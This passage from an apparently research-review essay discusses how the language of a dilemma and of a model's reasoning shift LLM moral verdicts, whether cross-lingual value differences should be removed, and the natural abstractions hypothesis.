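Farid and colleagues argue that similar moral reasoning can come from different training texts. Their evidence for similar reasoning came from Qwen. They traced phrases in the answers of another model, OLMo-2-32B, back to its training data and found that most of the matching web pages were in the language of the answer. Only about 3 per cent of the words in the English answers were copied from the matched text. Similar reasoning from different texts would be like independent witnesses agreeing on the order of events, but the study does not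 show both the similar reasoning and the different texts in one model.

### The language of the reasoning

When a model answers a Chinese dilemma in Chinese, the language of the dilemma and the language of its reasoning could each change its verdict. Li and colleagues separated these effects by also asking models to reason in Chinese about English dilemmas and in English about Chinese ones. Their study included 13 models, nine of which could be tested in all four combinations. In one dilemma, wealthy parents refused to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she took a paternity test. In their illustration, a model condemns the parents when it reasons in English and supports them when it reasons in Chinese.

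The researchers measured how far the share of "did wrong" verdicts moved, on average, when they changed only one of the two languages.

| Source of the dilemmas | Change of dilemma language | Change of reasoning language |
|---|---|---|
| 847 posts from Reddit, in English | 3.46 points | 7.16 points |
| 1,048 dilemmas adapted from a Chinese dataset | 3.34 points | 6.88 points |

The reasoning language therefore had about twice the effect on the overall share that the dilemma's language did, but it did not change twice as many individual verdicts. In most models, changing either language reversed similar numbers of verdicts on the Reddit dilemmas, and on the Chinese set, four models were clearly more sensitive to the dilemma's language. Changing the reasoning language seems to push verdicts more consistently in one direction, which moves the share further for the same number of changes. For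 example, if 10 verdicts in 100 become more lenient and 3 become harsher, 13 have changed and the share moves by 7 points. If 8 become more lenient and 5 become harsher, 13 have again changed, but the share moves by only 3 points.

The shift in Chinese was usually towards leniency. Li and colleagues point out that bilingual people also tend to judge more leniently when they reason in a foreign language. In Slobin's terms, the shift looks like thinking for speaking. But the Chinese reasoning was only about a quarter as long, and shorter reasoning tended to go with lenient verdicts. Without matching the lengths, it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from the language and how much from the shorter reasoning.

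When the researchers fitted their formula to each model's verdicts, the general severity b changed with the reasoning language, but the ranking of the moral considerations stayed fairly stable (average rank correlation 0.88). They call this "calibration drift" without "value drift". If so, developers could correct the drift by adjusting a model's general severity, which would be easier than changing its values.

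The phrase "stable values" overstates the evidence. The ranking has only seven considerations, and the correlation would still be 0.89 if three pairs of neighbours swapped places. An average over hundreds of stories can also hide changes in particular cases. In the study's example about the parents, equality came first in the English reasoning and loyalty in the Chinese. The study also covers only English and Chinese, so the leniency might appear in any language other than English.

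### Whether the differences should be removed

Hsieh and Lian (2026) argue in *Language Unalignability* that some concepts have no faithful counterpart in another language. One of their examples is the Mandarin phrase *xīnkǔ le*, roughly "you have worked hard". Its force depends on the speakers' relative status and on who owes what to whom. A model that always translates it as "good job" captures its average meaning but loses these distinctions.

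They treat a concept as a cloud of hidden states, one for each use of the word or phrase. A faithful map from one language's cloud to the other's has to meet two conditions:

- It brings the centres of the two clouds together.
- It keeps the order of each use's neighbours, so that uses which were close together remain close.

A concept is unalignable if no map meets both conditions within chosen tolerances. The map must send each use to an actual use in the other language, because otherwise sliding one cloud onto the other would always succeed. Whether a concept counts as unalignable also depends on the model and the tolerances, and Hsieh and Lian accept that it depends on the model.

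Their examples are honorifics, conversational phrases and words whose meaning has changed over the centuries, and they mention value alignment only as a possible extension. Their evidence is also indirect, because it doesn't measure the cloud of a particular concept. In one test, language family predicted translation quality and script did not, but the amount of data available for a language also predicted it. In a study of Yami, a small language of Taiwan, training the neurons that seemed specific to Yami worked no better than training random ones.

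Still, the argument is right that making models uniform carries a real risk. A developer who forces every language's concept of respect to match the English one could remove distinctions that matter to speakers of the other languages. Researchers may not notice, because most datasets and theories of values are in English and Western in outlook, as *VALUEFLOW* (2026) points out.

The case for uniformity is strongest where a wrong answer could seriously hurt someone. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) found that one model's representations of refusal carry over between languages to varying degrees, and poorly from the least-served languages. Speakers of those languages may get weaker safety guarantees, a difference that is hard to defend as respect for culture. Li and colleagues add that users receive different moral verdicts without knowing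 that the language affected them.

Uniform behaviour does not require identical concepts, so these two concerns conflict less than they seem to. A model can keep every distinction in *xīnkǔ le* and still refuse the same dangerous requests in every language. The concerns do conflict on questions such as how much say a family should have in a relative's medical care, where communities differ and a bad answer can do harm.

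When a model answers differently in different languages, it helps to check whether using a language brings its answers closer to what speakers of that language think. So far, many differences fail that test. The models in Farid and colleagues' study agreed least with the Hindi speakers when answering in Hindi. In Li and colleagues' study, the models were already more lenient than the answers in the Chinese dataset, and most became even more lenient in Chinese. Claude's answers about the plates of fruit also failed the test. Differences that fail it are better treated as errors than as cultural adaptation.

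### Values and the things people care about

Wentworth thought it likely that his natural abstractions hypothesis was true and that the things people care about are natural abstractions. Some people take the hypothesis to mean that AI systems will learn human values as a simple concept, and one essay attributed this broader view to him with a probability of about 70 per cent. He replied in a comment that the figure was for his narrower claim, and that he had since raised it to at least 85 per cent. He was less certain whether human values are themselves a natural abstraction, and said the main kind of argument against this was the wide differences in values between distant cultures.

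To judge the parents in the paternity dilemma at all, a model needs concepts such as parent, pregnancy, money and addiction. Texts in many languages describe these things because they affect people's lives everywhere, so models plausibly learn similar concepts of them. But the verdict also depends on how much the parents owe the girlfriend, and two models that share all these concepts could still disagree about that.

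A community's values could still be natural in the same limited sense as a language's metaphor for time. A reader could learn what Hindi speakers usually consider fair from either of two large collections of their writing. It would then be useful for a capable model to learn shared concepts of the things people care about, and to record separately how each community weighs them. Such a model could accurately predict what most Hindi speakers would say about the parents, but that would not determine which community's weighting it should use when someone asks for its own advice.
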